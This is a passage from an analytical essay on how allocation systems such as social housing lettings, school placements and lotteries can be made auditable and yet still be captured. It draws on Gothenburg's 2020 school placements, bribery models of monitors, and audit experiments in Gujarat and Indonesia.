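Money is a more practical obstacle for small operators. PJM served about 51 million people in 2008, so its monitor's first budget came to around 18 cents per person a year. A housing office that lets 1,200 flats could not afford a similar monitor. Several councils could share one under a contract that no single council can end. If they also kept their records in a common format, the monitor would need to write its recomputation program only once and could then add each council's own rules.

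## Why an auditable system can still be captured

Even a well-protected monitor can use only the evidence an allocation system leaves behind. A system is auditable if every violation leaves enough evidence for an outsider to find and prove it. But someone who can influence the rules may be able to redirect the allocation without breaking them, and an audit will then find nothing wrong.

### What auditability requires

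To make its allocation system auditable, a housing office has to store, for each letting, the inputs as they stood that day, the version of the rules that applied, the decision, and any override with the name of the person who made it. If one of these is missing, an outsider may notice something odd without being able to prove a violation. For example, a flat that went to the applicant at rank 300 looks suspicious, but an office that kept no dated copy of its rules can claim the rules were different that month.

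The records also need protection so that nobody can alter them without leaving a trace. Outsiders need access to them, and someone must have the authority to act on what the outsiders find. Evidence can prove a violation even if everyone ignores it, but it then changes nothing. In the American transplant system, for example, staff recorded millions of bypasses of patients, and reviewers closed nearly all the cases they examined without action.

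The US standards institute NIST published the *Report of the Auditability Working Group*, in which a group advising on voting machines defined auditability as the transparency that lets people verify that a system worked correctly in an election and find the cause if it did not. The group distinguished between detecting an error, diagnosing it and correcting it. Noticing that two totals disagree is easier than finding out why, and knowing the cause doesn't help correct the total if the records needed to reconstruct it are gone.

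The group also described an error that no later audit can detect. If a machine records a vote wrongly and all later records repeat the mistake, officials can't discover it after the voter has gone home, because only the voter knows how they meant to vote. A similar problem arises if a housing clerk falsely records that an applicant refused a flat, because apart from the clerk, only the applicant knows that the refusal never happened. The office can reduce this risk by notifying applicants of every refusal it records in their name, while the flat is still empty.

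### Commitments and lotteries

A cryptographic commitment can protect records against later alteration. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) compares it to a sealed envelope. Software turns a file into a short code and an opening key. The operator publishes the code, which does not reveal the file's contents, and keeps the file and key secret. When the operator later reveals both, anyone can check that they match the code. Finding a different file that also matches is practically impossible.

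Suppose the housing office draws lots for one flat among ten applicants, numbered 0 to 9. Before entries close, the office picks a secret number $a$ from 0 to 9 and publishes a commitment to it. After entries close, somebody from outside the office rolls a ten-sided die in public to get a second number, $b$. The office then opens its commitment, and the flat goes to applicant

$$w = (a + b) \bmod 10$$

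which is the last digit of the sum. If $a$ is 7 and $b$ is 5, applicant 2 wins.

With a fair die, every applicant has one chance in ten, whatever number the office picked. Without the commitment, the office could wait for the roll and then choose the winner. After a roll of 5, for instance, it could claim that its secret number had been 9 and give the flat to applicant 4. The office's number protects the draw against a loaded die. The draw is fair if at least one of the two numbers is random and whoever controls the other number can't learn the random one before fixing their own.

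The opening key is needed because there are only ten possible numbers. If the code depended on the number alone, anyone could calculate all ten codes and see which one the office had published. The key prevents this by adding a long random component.

An office that dislikes the result might claim to have lost its key. If the rules then let the die decide alone, the office's favourite has two ways to win, and the chance of winning rises from 10 to 20 percent unless $a$ is zero. Kroll and colleagues note that observers can see that an operator has failed to open a commitment, but not what the commitment contained. The office should therefore deposit its number and key with the monitor before anyone rolls the die.

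Larger lotteries use the combined number as a seed, from which software calculates as many random-looking values as it needs. The same seed always produces the same values, so a monitor can replay the whole draw. The annual American lottery for 50,000 residence visas could not be replayed when Kroll's team studied it, because the software took its random numbers from the computer's operating system. A second run would have picked different winners, so even someone with all the code and data could not have confirmed a result. The lottery for 2012 initially reported incorrect results because of programming errors and lax management.

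A monitor also has to confirm that the draw used the agreed seed. Kroll and colleagues cite an employee of an American lottery association who was convicted of installing software on the system that controlled the draw. He used the information it gathered to buy winning tickets.

Commitments can also protect decisions that involve no chance. The housing office could publish separate commitments to its rules, an applicant's data and the outcome. A technique called a zero-knowledge proof can then show that these rules, applied to these data, produce this outcome, without revealing any of the three. The public could check the decision while the applicant's medical history stayed private.

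This establishes procedural regularity, meaning that the office fixed its rules in advance and applied them consistently. Kroll's team acknowledges that procedural regularity doesn't make the rules good policy. It also doesn't make the data true, since a commitment to an invented refusal will open just as correctly as a commitment to a real one.

### Software independence

Commitments show that a file has stayed the same, but the software that processed it may have been faulty from the start. Rivest and Wack (2006), in *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems*, proposed that voting systems be software-independent, meaning that an undetected fault in the software cannot cause an undetectable change in the result. A touch-screen machine that stores votes only in its own memory fails this test because the only records come from the software in question. If the machine also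 prints a paper record for the voter to check, it passes, because officials can count the paper.

The software-independence standard is meant to make errors and tampering detectable, not to prevent them. Rivest and Wack thought it unrealistic to expect anyone to keep all errors and tampering out of complex voting software. They call a system strongly software-independent if officials can also correct the result without holding the election again. In one incident they cite, a voting system that should have been able to store 10,000 votes could store only 3,000. It lost 4,400 votes, and officials had to rerun part of the election.

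A housing office can meet the standard if applicants have confirmed their data and the office keeps copies of the data and rules outside its letting program. A monitor can then recompute every letting without trusting that program. But if nobody does the calculation, a fault could still send flats to the wrong people for years, much as MISO's software error lasted for about eight years. Rivest and Wack warn that if a system's checks are too difficult to use, the system soon depends on its software again.

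Checks by the people affected can be powerful even if many of them don't bother. In some cryptographic voting schemes, each voter has at least an even chance of catching an altered vote. If applicants had the same chance of noticing an invented refusal, the probability that ten of them all missed one would be

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} \approx 0.001$$

A dishonest clerk would pick victims who had moved house or couldn't read the notice. Voting has a similar weakness, because a blind voter may need software to check the printed ballot.

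### Gothenburg's school placements

In spring 2020 the Swedish city of Gothenburg used an algorithm for the first time to allocate school places. The round covered about 12,000 pupils, according to the city's announcement *Nya beslut om skolplaceringar i grundskolan*. The city's rules measured distance along the walking or cycling route and entitled pupils in years 7 to 9 to a school within about eight kilometres, but the program measured distance in a straight line.

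The difference between straight-line and road distance mattered because a large river divides Gothenburg. In an invented example, a child who lived 1.5 kilometres from a school across the water, but nine kilometres away by road, would have ranked above a child who had a two-kilometre walk to it. Charlotta Kronblad, a researcher whose son was one of the pupils, describes the results in a chapter of *Algorithmic Rule* (2025), a book from the European policy foundation FEPS. About a hundred children from one central district got places on the other side of the river, and the program split her son's class among eight schools.

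Each family knew only its own address, preferences and result. Because the program allocated all the places together, one child's wrong placement could push out a second child, who could then push out a third. Parents noticed the pattern only when they compared their children's placements, and even then they couldn't recompute the allocation without the code and everyone else's data.

The city's own auditors did have access. In March 2021 they formally criticised the school board, a step they reserve for especially serious failings, according to Göteborgs Stad's *Stadsrevisionens granskning av verksamhetsåret 2020 avslutad* (2021). As Kronblad recounts, they found that the school authority had ignored warnings from head teachers and the software's developers about the straight-line distances. It had also used wrong addresses for some schools and given too little weight to parents' wishes.

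Officials made only a few spot checks before publishing the placements, partly because they feared that administrators would be tempted to alter individual decisions. This fear had some basis, since Göteborgs Stad's *Extern granskning av arbetet med skolval och skolplaceringar är klar* (2020) reports an outside review's finding that guardians, managers and politicians had exerted improper influence on individuals. But the authority could have let a monitor examine the placements without giving it the power to change them.

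Kronblad had already gone to court in May 2020. She asked the court to rule on whether the whole process was legal, since correcting her son's place would not have helped the other children. She argued that the decisions were fully automated, which Swedish law did not yet allow for municipalities. The city replied that the system had only supported human decisions. The court held that Kronblad had to disprove the city's claims, and that her statistics on the placements were not enough. She couldn't submit the code because the city had never given it to her, despite repeated requests. Two higher courts refused to hear her appeals, the second after she had submitted the auditors' report, and no court examined the algorithm.

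Kronblad was a party to this case, so her account gives one side, but the auditors' report supports her on the main facts. The usual rule that claimants must prove their case is reasonable, because an authority that had to prove every decision lawful would have little time for other work. But the rule works badly when the defendant holds all the evidence. FEPS notes that Swedish courts sometimes shift the burden of proof in that situation, and that this court could have requested the code.

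A published commitment to the code would have proved which version the city had used, but only if someone with the power to demand the code had done so. The authority offered to correct the placements of 450 children whose schools were more than eight kilometres away, but most of the other errors remained. Stockholm School of Economics' *AI and Algorithms in Public Sector Decision Making* (2022) reports that over 1,000 children were wrongly placed, and Kronblad writes that several hundred spent all their lower secondary years in schools the program had assigned by mistake.

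Afterwards, the city promised rules that followed the school law more clearly. According to Göteborgs Stad's *Skolval 2020 internrevision och åtgärdsplan*, politicians on the school board would also get more information about the process and more influence over it. More information should help them notice errors, but more influence is riskier because the outside review later named politicians among those who had exerted improper influence.

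### Capture and its targets

Capture means steering a system, its rules or its monitor towards a private interest and away from the stated purpose. The term comes from the study of regulators that end up serving the industries they regulate, but it applies equally to a housing office.

To prove capture, an accuser has to identify a purpose specific enough to compare with the results, show that the allocation moved away from it, and show that a party who gained from the change brought it about. In Gothenburg, the straight-line method must have helped some families who lived close to a popular school across the river. But there is no evidence that any of them influenced the code, so this was an error rather than capture.

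Procedures can favour a group without naming it. McCubbins, in *Computational Environments as Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control*, summarises earlier work by political scientists on how legislators control government agencies. By deciding what information an agency must collect and whose views it must hear, legislators can "deck-stack" the process towards the groups they favour. They have less need to watch individual decisions, because the procedure keeps producing results those groups like.

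An interest that wants more flats for its own people has several possible targets.

| Target | What a private interest could do in a housing office | What recomputation would show |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Persuade the council to award points for something its people have | Nothing |
| Inputs | Write letters that exaggerate its people's hardship | Nothing, unless the monitor traces the letters to their source |
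| Exceptions | Add a category to the emergency list that fits mainly its people | More exceptions, all valid |
| Operator | Offer jobs to clerks who help it | Residuals, if clerks break the rules, but nothing if they only give its people better advice |
| Monitor | Get the council to hire a monitor that will not ask awkward questions | Whatever that monitor chooses to publish |
| Remedy | Persuade the council to take no action on the findings | Violations that continue after the monitor reports them |

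McCubbins, writing as a Google engineer, recommends that agencies standardise the software around their algorithms, including the parts that manage data and install new versions. This would make oversight easier, because inspectors would not have to learn a new system at every agency. It would also make the software a more valuable target, because anyone who gained control of it could influence many allocations at once.

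### The argument

The case for separating auditability from resistance to capture has three premises:

1. An audit compares decisions with the rules in force.
2. Whoever controls the rules, the inputs or the exceptions can change who receives a good while every decision still matches the rules.
3. Capture can work through that control.

It follows that a clean audit is compatible with capture.

Let $R(x, e)$ be the allocation of flats that rules $R$ require for inputs $x$ and exceptions $e$. An audit is clean if the actual allocation equals $R(x, e)$. Suppose a private interest gets the council to replace $R$ with $R'$, which gives more flats to its people. Staff now follow $R'$, and the monitor also uses $R'$ to recompute the allocation because it is the rule in force. The audit is therefore clean, even if half the flats go to different households than they would have under $R$.

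The conclusion is modest. It doesn't say that capture always works this way, since a bribed clerk who ignores the ranking will leave residuals. Nor does it make a clean audit worthless. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that someone has captured the office, and that half of all captors would use lawful means. If the audit always catches the rest and never accuses an honest office, a clean result lowers the chance of capture to

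$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.5}{0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8} \approx 0.11$$

If nine in ten captors would use lawful means, a clean audit lowers the chance that the system has been captured only to 18 percent. A clean audit is therefore weakest as evidence that a system has not been captured by interests with enough influence to change the rules.

Some features that make a system auditable may also help these interests. A company that has a precise formula and a program that recomputes it can test several drafts of a new clause and see which gives its employees the most flats. Kroll and colleagues make the related point that people who know which facts a scoring rule counts have a reason to change the ones that are easy to change. The score then measures less of what its designers wanted.

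Results can also be unfair when no one has captured the system. In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, Kim (2017) argues in response to Kroll's team that technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes, because the causes of bias often lie in society and not in the code. An office could prove that it applied the same formula to everyone even though the formula rewarded advantages that one group has rarely had.

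### A lawful change of points

Suppose the housing office lets 1,200 flats a year and its founding policy is to house the people in greatest need. The council then votes to give 40 extra points to anyone who starts work before 6 a.m. within three kilometres of the main estate. Nearly everyone who qualifies works for one warehouse company, though the clause names no employer. The change raises the number of flats that go to the company's staff from 36 a year to 156, or from 3 percent of the total to 13 percent.

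The monitor then runs all its checks.

| Check | Result after the change |
|---|---|
| Recomputation under the new rules | No residuals except 24 valid emergencies |
| Reserve for wheelchair users | Met every month |
| Justified envy | None, since the warehouse staff now rank higher |
| Drift | A sharp rise in one employer's share, which the council's vote explains |
| Rerun of the year without the new clause | 120 flats go to other households |

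The drift test raises an alarm, but the council voted for this change, so the monitor would be justified in adopting a new baseline. After that, 156 flats a year would count as normal.

Rerunning the year without the clause shows who gained and how much, but not whether this was capture. Councillors may have learned that no buses run before six and that early workers were sleeping in their cars, and warehouse staff happened to be the largest such group. Or the company's lawyer may have drafted the clause and adjusted the hour and the distance until they fitted the company's staff list, and councillors then passed it without asking who would benefit.

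Both versions produce the same rules, inputs and lettings, so no test of the allocation records can tell them apart. The evidence that could distinguish them is in drafts, meetings, donations and correspondence, which auditors of lettings seldom see.

Fixing the rules in advance wouldn't have prevented this either. The council could have published a commitment to the new formula a year before it took effect, and the company's staff would still have qualified. Early commitment makes it hard to tailor a rule to one person whose application has already arrived, but it does little to prevent a rule that favors a group whose characteristics are stable and well known. Some rules written in general terms can even single out individuals. Kroll's team gives the example of extra weight for a particular postcode, gender and birth month.

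### Objections

One objection is that an auditor may compare the allocation with the system's founding purpose instead of its current rules. This is partly right. Gothenburg's auditors compared a program with law that the city had to obey, and criticised it even though it did exactly what its developers had coded. If the housing auditor also looked beyond the current rules, it might find that the people housed had previously spent an average of 11 months in temporary accommodation, compared with 14 before the change. That would be evidence that the office was moving away from those in greatest need.

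However, a purpose is usually vaguer than a rule. The council could reply that a worker who sleeps in a car is in great need too, and the auditor would have to decide which kind of need counts more. Such judgements give the company a reason to influence the auditor, and the council could also rewrite the stated purpose. The objection is strongest where a higher law sets a measurable standard, as it did for walking distances in Sweden. Elsewhere, an audit against purpose can raise a well-founded suspicion. The argument still holds for audits against current rules, which are more common.

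Another objection is that a public log of rule changes would expose capture. Decisions would still follow the rules, so whoever controlled the rules would still control the decisions, but they might not be able to keep this secret. If the log listed the date, sponsor and expected effect of the early-shift clause, a journalist could identify the company in an afternoon.

A log of rule changes works less well for inputs and exceptions. If the company writes misleading letters about its employees' hardship, no rule changes, so the log records nothing. It also records nothing when a group gains by preventing change. Airlines with historic slots at European airports benefit as long as the precedence rule stays in place, and a campaign to keep it would not appear in the log.

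One objection to the third premise is that companies may not try to influence the rules if they expect journalists or auditors to find out. Rivest and Wack also link detection to deterrence, but only where someone can identify the people responsible and hold them to account. A company that openly asked for a clause has broken no law and may be proud of its success. Even clear records may not deter if nobody acts on them, as with the transplant bypasses. The next section takes up the empirical question of how well audits deter misconduct.

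Deterrence may also change how companies try to influence allocations more than whether they try. A company that fears an audit of lettings will stop bribing clerks and start lobbying the council. This would still be an improvement, because lobbying takes longer, costs more and gives opponents a chance to object. But it would also mean that more captured systems pass their audits.

### Four combinations

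Auditability and resistance to capture can vary separately. A lottery for identical flats, open to every adult resident, has no points to adjust in anyone's favour, and commitments let a monitor replay it. A system can also resist capture without being auditable. If people who fish the same river draw numbered pebbles from a bag each morning for the best places, an outsider has no record to check later, but favouring anyone would be hard because they all watch the draw and would notice a new rule immediately.

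Parents could not audit Gothenburg's system, and it was not well protected. Anyone able to influence the code could have favoured particular schools or districts, and families would have had little chance of proving it. Nobody has shown that a private interest did this.

| | Easy to capture | Hard to capture |
|---|---|---|
| **Auditable** | The housing office, where one employer can obtain a lawful change of points | An open lottery for identical flats, with commitments and a public draw |
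| **Not auditable** | Gothenburg's school placements in 2020, as far as parents could check them | A daily draw of pebbles for fishing places, with everyone watching and no records |

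## Measures against capture and the evidence for them

A monitor that finds a violation can report it or accept payment to stay silent. Economists analyse this choice with a model that Jean Tirole published in 1986. In the model, a principal relies on a supervisor for information about an agent, and the agent may pay the supervisor to misreport it. In the housing example, the council is the principal, the monitor is the supervisor and the office is the agent.

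### When a monitor will report

Suppose the monitor has proof that staff let flats to their friends. Exposure would cost the operator 100,000 in fines and lost funding, so the operator would pay up to 100,000 to prevent it. The monitor would get only half the value of a bribe, because they would have to hide the money or accept something less useful, such as a job for a relative. The largest bribe would therefore be worth 50,000 to the monitor, and the council could match it by offering the same amount as a reward for reporting.

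A second check greatly reduces the reward needed to keep a monitor honest. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that another body will expose the breach, and that a monitor that stayed silent must then pay a penalty of 100,000. Silence now saves the operator only 70,000 on average, so that is the most it will offer. The bribe is worth 35,000 to the monitor, or 5,000 after subtracting the expected penalty of 30,000, so a reward of 5,000 is enough to get the monitor to report the breach.

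Let $L$ be the operator's loss from exposure, $k$ the share of a bribe's value that the monitor enjoys, $q$ the chance that the second check exposes the breach, and $F$ the penalty for silence. The monitor will report if the reward $w$ satisfies

$$w \ge k(1-q)L - qF$$

With these figures, the council wouldn't need to offer any reward if the second check had at least a one in three chance of success. The table shows the results when the other assumptions vary.

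| Case | Largest bribe | Worth to the monitor | Expected penalty | Reward needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second check | 100,000 | 50,000 | 0 | 50,000 |
| 20 percent chance of exposure | 80,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 30 percent chance | 70,000 | 35,000 | 30,000 | 5,000 |
| 30 percent, but a bribe keeps 80 percent of its value | 70,000 | 56,000 | 30,000 | 26,000 |
| 30 percent, but exposure costs the operator 200,000 | 140,000 | 70,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 |

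As the last row shows, doubling the operator's fine also makes it worthwhile for the operator to offer the monitor a larger bribe. A council that doubles the fine should therefore strengthen the monitor's incentives at the same time.

The calculation assumes that both sides care only about average gains and losses, that the second body is honest, and that the monitor can hide evidence but not invent it. If the monitor could invent evidence, a large reward would encourage false accusations. The penalty must also apply only to a monitor that knew about the breach. If the council can't tell whether a monitor hid a breach or missed it, good monitors may refuse the job.

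The figure of one half is a guess and may not be constant. In Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort's *A theory of supervision with endogenous transaction costs*, the cost of colluding depends on how much is at stake, how accurate the supervision is and how much the supervisor dislikes risk.

An operator can also pay the monitor in advance to stop looking. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extended Tirole's model to cover this. In a simple version without a second check, suppose that each investigation costs the monitor $c$ and finds a breach with probability $p$. The monitor gains $pw - c$ on average by investigating, and a bribe worth up to $kpL$ by agreeing not to. The reward must then be at least

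$$w \ge kL + \frac{c}{p}$$

If an investigation costs 2,000, the reward rises from 50,000 to 70,000 when the chance of finding a breach is 10 percent, but only to 52,500 when the chance is 80 percent. Bac and Kucuksenel likewise found that the principal can ignore advance payments if supervision is likely to produce information at low cost. Recomputing lettings takes little work once the program exists, but tracing payslips to employers is slow and usually finds nothing. A monitor is therefore more likely to accept money to stop checking inputs than to stop recomputing.

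### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The prospect of repeat business can keep a monitor silent as effectively as a bribe can. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this in a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had been required to hire private auditors to measure emissions on three visits a year and send a report to the regulator. The rules already contained safeguards. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for an inaccurate report. But auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300). That was less than the cost of taking the measurements, so auditors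 were probably not taking all of them.

All 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions took part, and the researchers randomly selected half in each region for a new system. These plants had to use a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central pool. *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials of social policies, gives the fee as 45,000 rupees per audit. Independent engineers repeated 20 percent of the readings on unannounced visits, and in the second year the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy, as measured by these checks.

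Under the old system, 29 percent of readings falsely showed compliance, many of them just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report compliance falsely. The old system's readings were also lower on average than the engineers', and the new system closed 50 to 70 percent of that gap. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and comparing each auditor's work across the two showed a similar improvement. This suggests that the improvement came from the incentives rather than from selecting more honest auditors.

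The plants responded by cutting their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties, made the largest cuts. Better reports could reduce emissions because the regulator punished plants when it had evidence of serious violations.

The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because the treated plants received all of them together. The fixed fee was nearly twice the 24,000 rupees that plants under the old system reported paying on average, so higher pay may have mattered as well as independence. Duflo and colleagues also found non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped. In 2015 the regulator issued guidelines that require random assignment, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. A regulator elsewhere that adopted only random assignment could not count on the same results.

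### Village roads in Indonesia

More frequent audits can also reduce misconduct even when the auditors may be corrupt. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 Javanese villages that were about to surface a dirt road with government money. He randomly selected 283 to be told, after the award but before construction, that the government's audit agency would certainly examine their project. The others faced the usual audit chance of about 4 percent.

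To measure theft, engineers dug samples from each finished road and estimated how much material it contained. The team also asked local suppliers about prices and villagers about wages, then compared the road's estimated cost with what officials had claimed. It built test roads to find out how much material is normally lost during honest construction.

Audits in Indonesia reduced missing spending from 27.7 to 19.2 percent, according to J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, even though many people considered the auditing agency corrupt. The audits worked best where officials faced an election soon. This fits the penalties officials faced, since prosecutions were rare but auditors read their findings aloud at an open village meeting.

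Nearly a fifth of the money still went missing even though everyone knew the auditors were coming. More audits can't make up for weak evidence, and Olken points out that most of the auditors' findings concerned procedure and would not have proved a crime.

Officials also gave more project jobs to their relatives in the audited villages. Hiring a relative who does the work leaves no gap in the accounts, so auditors have trouble detecting it. Olken treats this as suggestive evidence that one form of corruption can replace another. The experiment covered a single round of projects, so it doesn't show whether officials would have found other ways around the audits over several years.

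### Applying the field evidence to allocation systems

The Gujarat reform is easiest to copy where one regulator oversees many operators. In New York City, employers that use automated hiring tools and the vendors of those tools now choose and pay the auditors. The city could instead collect audit fees from the employers and assign the auditors itself. A national housing regulator could rotate a pool of monitors among local offices. Random assignment is of little use for a single grid operator with one specialised monitor, but an outside body could still re-check a sample of that monitor's work.

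Re-checks are easier in some ways for allocation systems than for factories, because a second monitor with the same records can recompute a decision exactly, whereas pollution levels may change between visits. But some facts about an allocation are quickly lost. For example, an applicant may not remember a month later whether a clerk phoned about a flat. Monitors should therefore re-check refusals within days.

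Software also makes it affordable to recompute every letting if the office keeps good records. But the monitor must still check the inputs by sampling, so recomputing every letting is not equivalent to the full audits in Indonesia, where inspectors visited the roads.

The rise in jobs for relatives is the most useful warning for a monitor. Suppose that after monitoring begins, the housing office's unexplained lettings fall from 48 to 20 a year, while lettings recorded as emergencies rise from 24 to 50. There are 28 fewer unexplained lettings, but 26 more flats now bypass the ranking with a recorded excuse. The monitor should measure every route around the ranking before and after it starts checking any one of them.

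Neither experiment tested what happens when the people under audit can influence the standard. The plants faced fixed pollution limits, and the villages had to account for money they had already received. The results are good evidence that audits can reduce hidden violations, but they have little bearing on cases where a company persuades a council to change its points formula.

### Auditing winners when nobody pays

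In many allocation systems, people pay nothing for the good, so they have a reason to exaggerate how much they need it. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet, 2025) shows how a planner can discourage this with a few audits.

Suppose five departments of a charity share a computer that only one can use each day. Every morning each department learns how valuable the computer would be to it that day, on a scale from 0 to 1, and reports a figure. The planner gives the computer to the department with the highest report. Afterwards the planner can pay for an audit that reveals the computer's true value to the winner that day. The planner can't take the day back or impose a fine, but it can bar a department that lied from using the computer again.

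A lie can gain a department at most 1. If the planner audits winners with probability $p$ and the department expects future days worth $V$ in total, honesty is the better choice when

$$pV \ge 1$$

A 2 percent chance of an audit is enough to keep a department honest if it expects 50 units of future value, but a department that expects 4 units needs a 25 percent chance. Near the end, when less than one unit of future value remains, even a certain audit won't deter a lie.

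If the planner audits at a fixed rate $p$, the total value lost through misallocation is at most $K(K-1)/p$ for $K$ claimants, and the planner needs $pT$ audits on average over $T$ rounds. For five departments, 10,000 daily rounds and a 10 percent audit rate, the loss is at most 200 units and the planner needs about 1,000 audits.

The researchers' better method adjusts the rate to each claimant's remaining future. It keeps the loss to at most $K^2$, or 25 units for five departments, however long the system runs. The expected number of audits grows no faster than

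$$\frac{K^3 \log T}{c}$$

up to a constant factor, where $c$ is a minimum value that at least one claimant always places on the good. Going from a thousand rounds to a million only doubles $\log T$. The number of claimants matters much more, because doubling it multiplies this limit by eight.

The planner does not initially know how often each department deserves to win, and has to estimate this from reports that the departments may distort. The mechanism solves this by letting departments challenge the estimates. If the estimate for one department is too high, the planner audits that department too rarely, which lets it lie more and gives the others a reason to object. If the estimate is too low, the planner audits the department too often, and the department itself will object.

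Dai and colleagues prove that keeping the loss low can require some auditing. In some cases, if the expected number of audits stays below a certain constant, the loss must grow at least as fast as $\sqrt{T/\log T}$, up to a constant factor. It is still unknown whether a fixed number of audits could keep the loss from growing at all.

The main result assumes that every audit reveals the winner's true value. A version from May 2026 relaxes this assumption in two ways. If every winner can distort an audit by up to the same amount, all claimants exaggerate equally, so their order stays the same and the guarantees survive. Random errors do more damage. If audits go wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, the possible loss includes an extra term that grows with $\varepsilon T \log T$. For 10,000 rounds, an error rate of 1 percent would keep the loss at roughly the order of $\sqrt{T}$, ignoring logarithms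 and the effect of the number of claimants. The guarantee of honest behaviour also weakens, because claimants may now gain by departing from the recommended strategy.

The method suits claimants that come back repeatedly, such as departments that share equipment. A household that has just received a flat has little to lose from exclusion. Hospitals do return for organs, but excluding one would punish patients who had not lied. The model also includes no separate monitor who could be bribed. Its better method guarantees that a mostly honest equilibrium exists, but not that claimants will settle on it.

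### Putting rules, inputs and exceptions in separate hands

A council could separate control of the rules, inputs and exceptions by writing the rules itself, taking applicants' incomes directly from the tax office and letting an independent panel decide emergency cases. Lettings staff would then run the system but could not falsify an income or declare an emergency to help a favoured applicant.

This protects the inputs and exceptions better than the rules. A company that gets a favourable clause through the council doesn't need help from the tax office or the panel. Separation can even make it more likely that someone captures part of the system. If each of three bodies has an independent 10 percent chance of capture, the chance that at least one is captured is

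$$1 - 0.9^3 \approx 0.27$$

compared with 10 percent for a single body that holds all three powers. The damage from each capture should be smaller, but the gain is clearer when a decision needs agreement from two bodies. If a lettings officer and the panel must both approve an emergency, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of being corrupt, both are corrupt only 1 percent of the time.

A second signature offers little protection if the second person only confirms what the first has written. The panel should therefore see the original evidence, such as a fire report, as well as the officer's summary. This measure would change the arrangement in American organ procurement, where the same staff could skip patients and enter the reason for doing so.

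### Notice before a rule changes

A waiting period protects the rules by giving opponents time to object. In the housing example, the council could publish the draft early-shift clause 90 days before voting on it, with a recomputation showing that 120 flats a year would go to different households and that nearly all the people who gain work for one employer. The council might still approve the clause, but it couldn't plausibly claim that nobody knew who would benefit.

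The weakness is that those who gain usually have more reason to respond than those who lose. Suppose the clause gives the company's 600 eligible workers the extra 120 flats, at the expense of 6,000 other households on the list. On average, each worker's annual chance of a flat rises by 20 percentage points and each other household's falls by two. The company will send a lawyer to the hearing, but few of the other households will read the notice. A monitor can partly correct this imbalance by publishing a plain-language account of the effects on each group and sending it to tenants' organisations.

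Delay also helps anyone who benefits from an existing rule. Airlines with historic slots could use a long consultation to organise against reform. A housing office might also have to keep applying a harmful formula for months after discovering its effects. Urgent changes therefore need a faster route, but each one should have an expiry date and be reviewed by people who did not request it, because otherwise private interests would have a reason to call every proposal urgent.

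### Consequences that follow automatically

A private interest can block a remedy by persuading officials to ignore a finding. Automatic consequences protect against this. When staff skipped patients on American transplant lists more and more often, no set level of skipping required anyone to act. The housing council could decide in advance that if the monitor confirms three violations in a quarter, clerks lose the power to use the reason code "other" until an outside panel has reviewed the cases. The panel would have 30 days to publish its decision.

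A fixed threshold gives people a reason to stay just below it. Gujarat's auditors reported many plants as barely compliant, and a housing office might stop at two violations a quarter or dispute whether a third one counts. The monitor can check for results clustered just below the threshold, and the council can add a yearly limit to catch an office that repeatedly stops at two.

False alarms do more harm when they have automatic effects, so a drift alarm should trigger only a review of the files. A confirmed violation can justify stronger action, such as restoring the skipped applicant's place in the queue or suspending an officer's right to grant exceptions. In the bribery model, heavier consequences also increase what a violator would pay for the monitor's silence, so they are safer when someone regularly re-checks the monitor's work.

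### More than one monitor

If any of several monitors can expose a breach, an operator has to bribe all of them. Suppose $n$ monitors each have the same proof, and the council rewards only the first to report. To keep everyone silent, the operator must split its maximum bribe of 100,000 among them. Without a second check or penalties, the reward then needs to reach only

$$w \ge \frac{kL}{n}$$

This is 25,000 with two monitors and 10,000 with five. The monitors need separate contracts and their own access to the records. Otherwise a captured council could dismiss them all, or a dishonest office could give them all the same false data.

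The calculation applies once the monitors have found the breach, but having several monitors may make each one search less. Each can save money by relying on another to do the work, and rewarding only the first report makes searching less profitable. The council could instead pay one monitor to check everything and another to repeat a random 20 percent of the checks, as the engineers did in Gujarat. This costs less than full duplication and makes it clear who is responsible for each case.

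If monitors disagree, the operator can quote whichever report is more favorable. Publishing both sets of calculations would let readers see whether the monitors used different data or interpreted a rule differently.

### A right to complain for those passed over

People who lose a flat have a reason to protect themselves even if every official monitor stays silent. Giving them standing, the right to bring a complaint and have it decided, helps protect against favouritism by staff and misuse of exceptions. It also gives a captured monitor less control over what becomes public.

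Olken's experiment shows that monitoring works better when the monitors personally stand to lose. In some villages, his team distributed hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the road money. Attendance rose by about 40 percent, but total missing spending barely changed. The invitations substantially reduced missing wages, which villagers had a personal interest in claiming, but had no effect on missing materials. Materials made up about three-quarters of spending, and each villager could leave checking them to others.

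A skipped applicant has a similar personal interest but often doesn't know about the loss. For each flat, the housing office should automatically tell the highest-ranked applicant it skips that they were skipped, and give the general reason. The notice need not reveal the name or medical history of the person who got the flat, because the monitor can examine the file on the skipped applicant's behalf. If the complaint reaches a court, the monitor should be required to produce the relevant records. Otherwise the applicant could end up like the Gothenburg parent who had to disprove the city's claims without access to its code.

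Complaints should go directly to the monitor or another outside body. In Indonesia, Olken's team also distributed anonymous comment forms. These reduced missing spending in some cases, but only when schools handed them out. When village governments were involved, local elites could direct the forms to their supporters. A housing office could discourage complaints if applicants had to collect the form from the clerk who passed them over.

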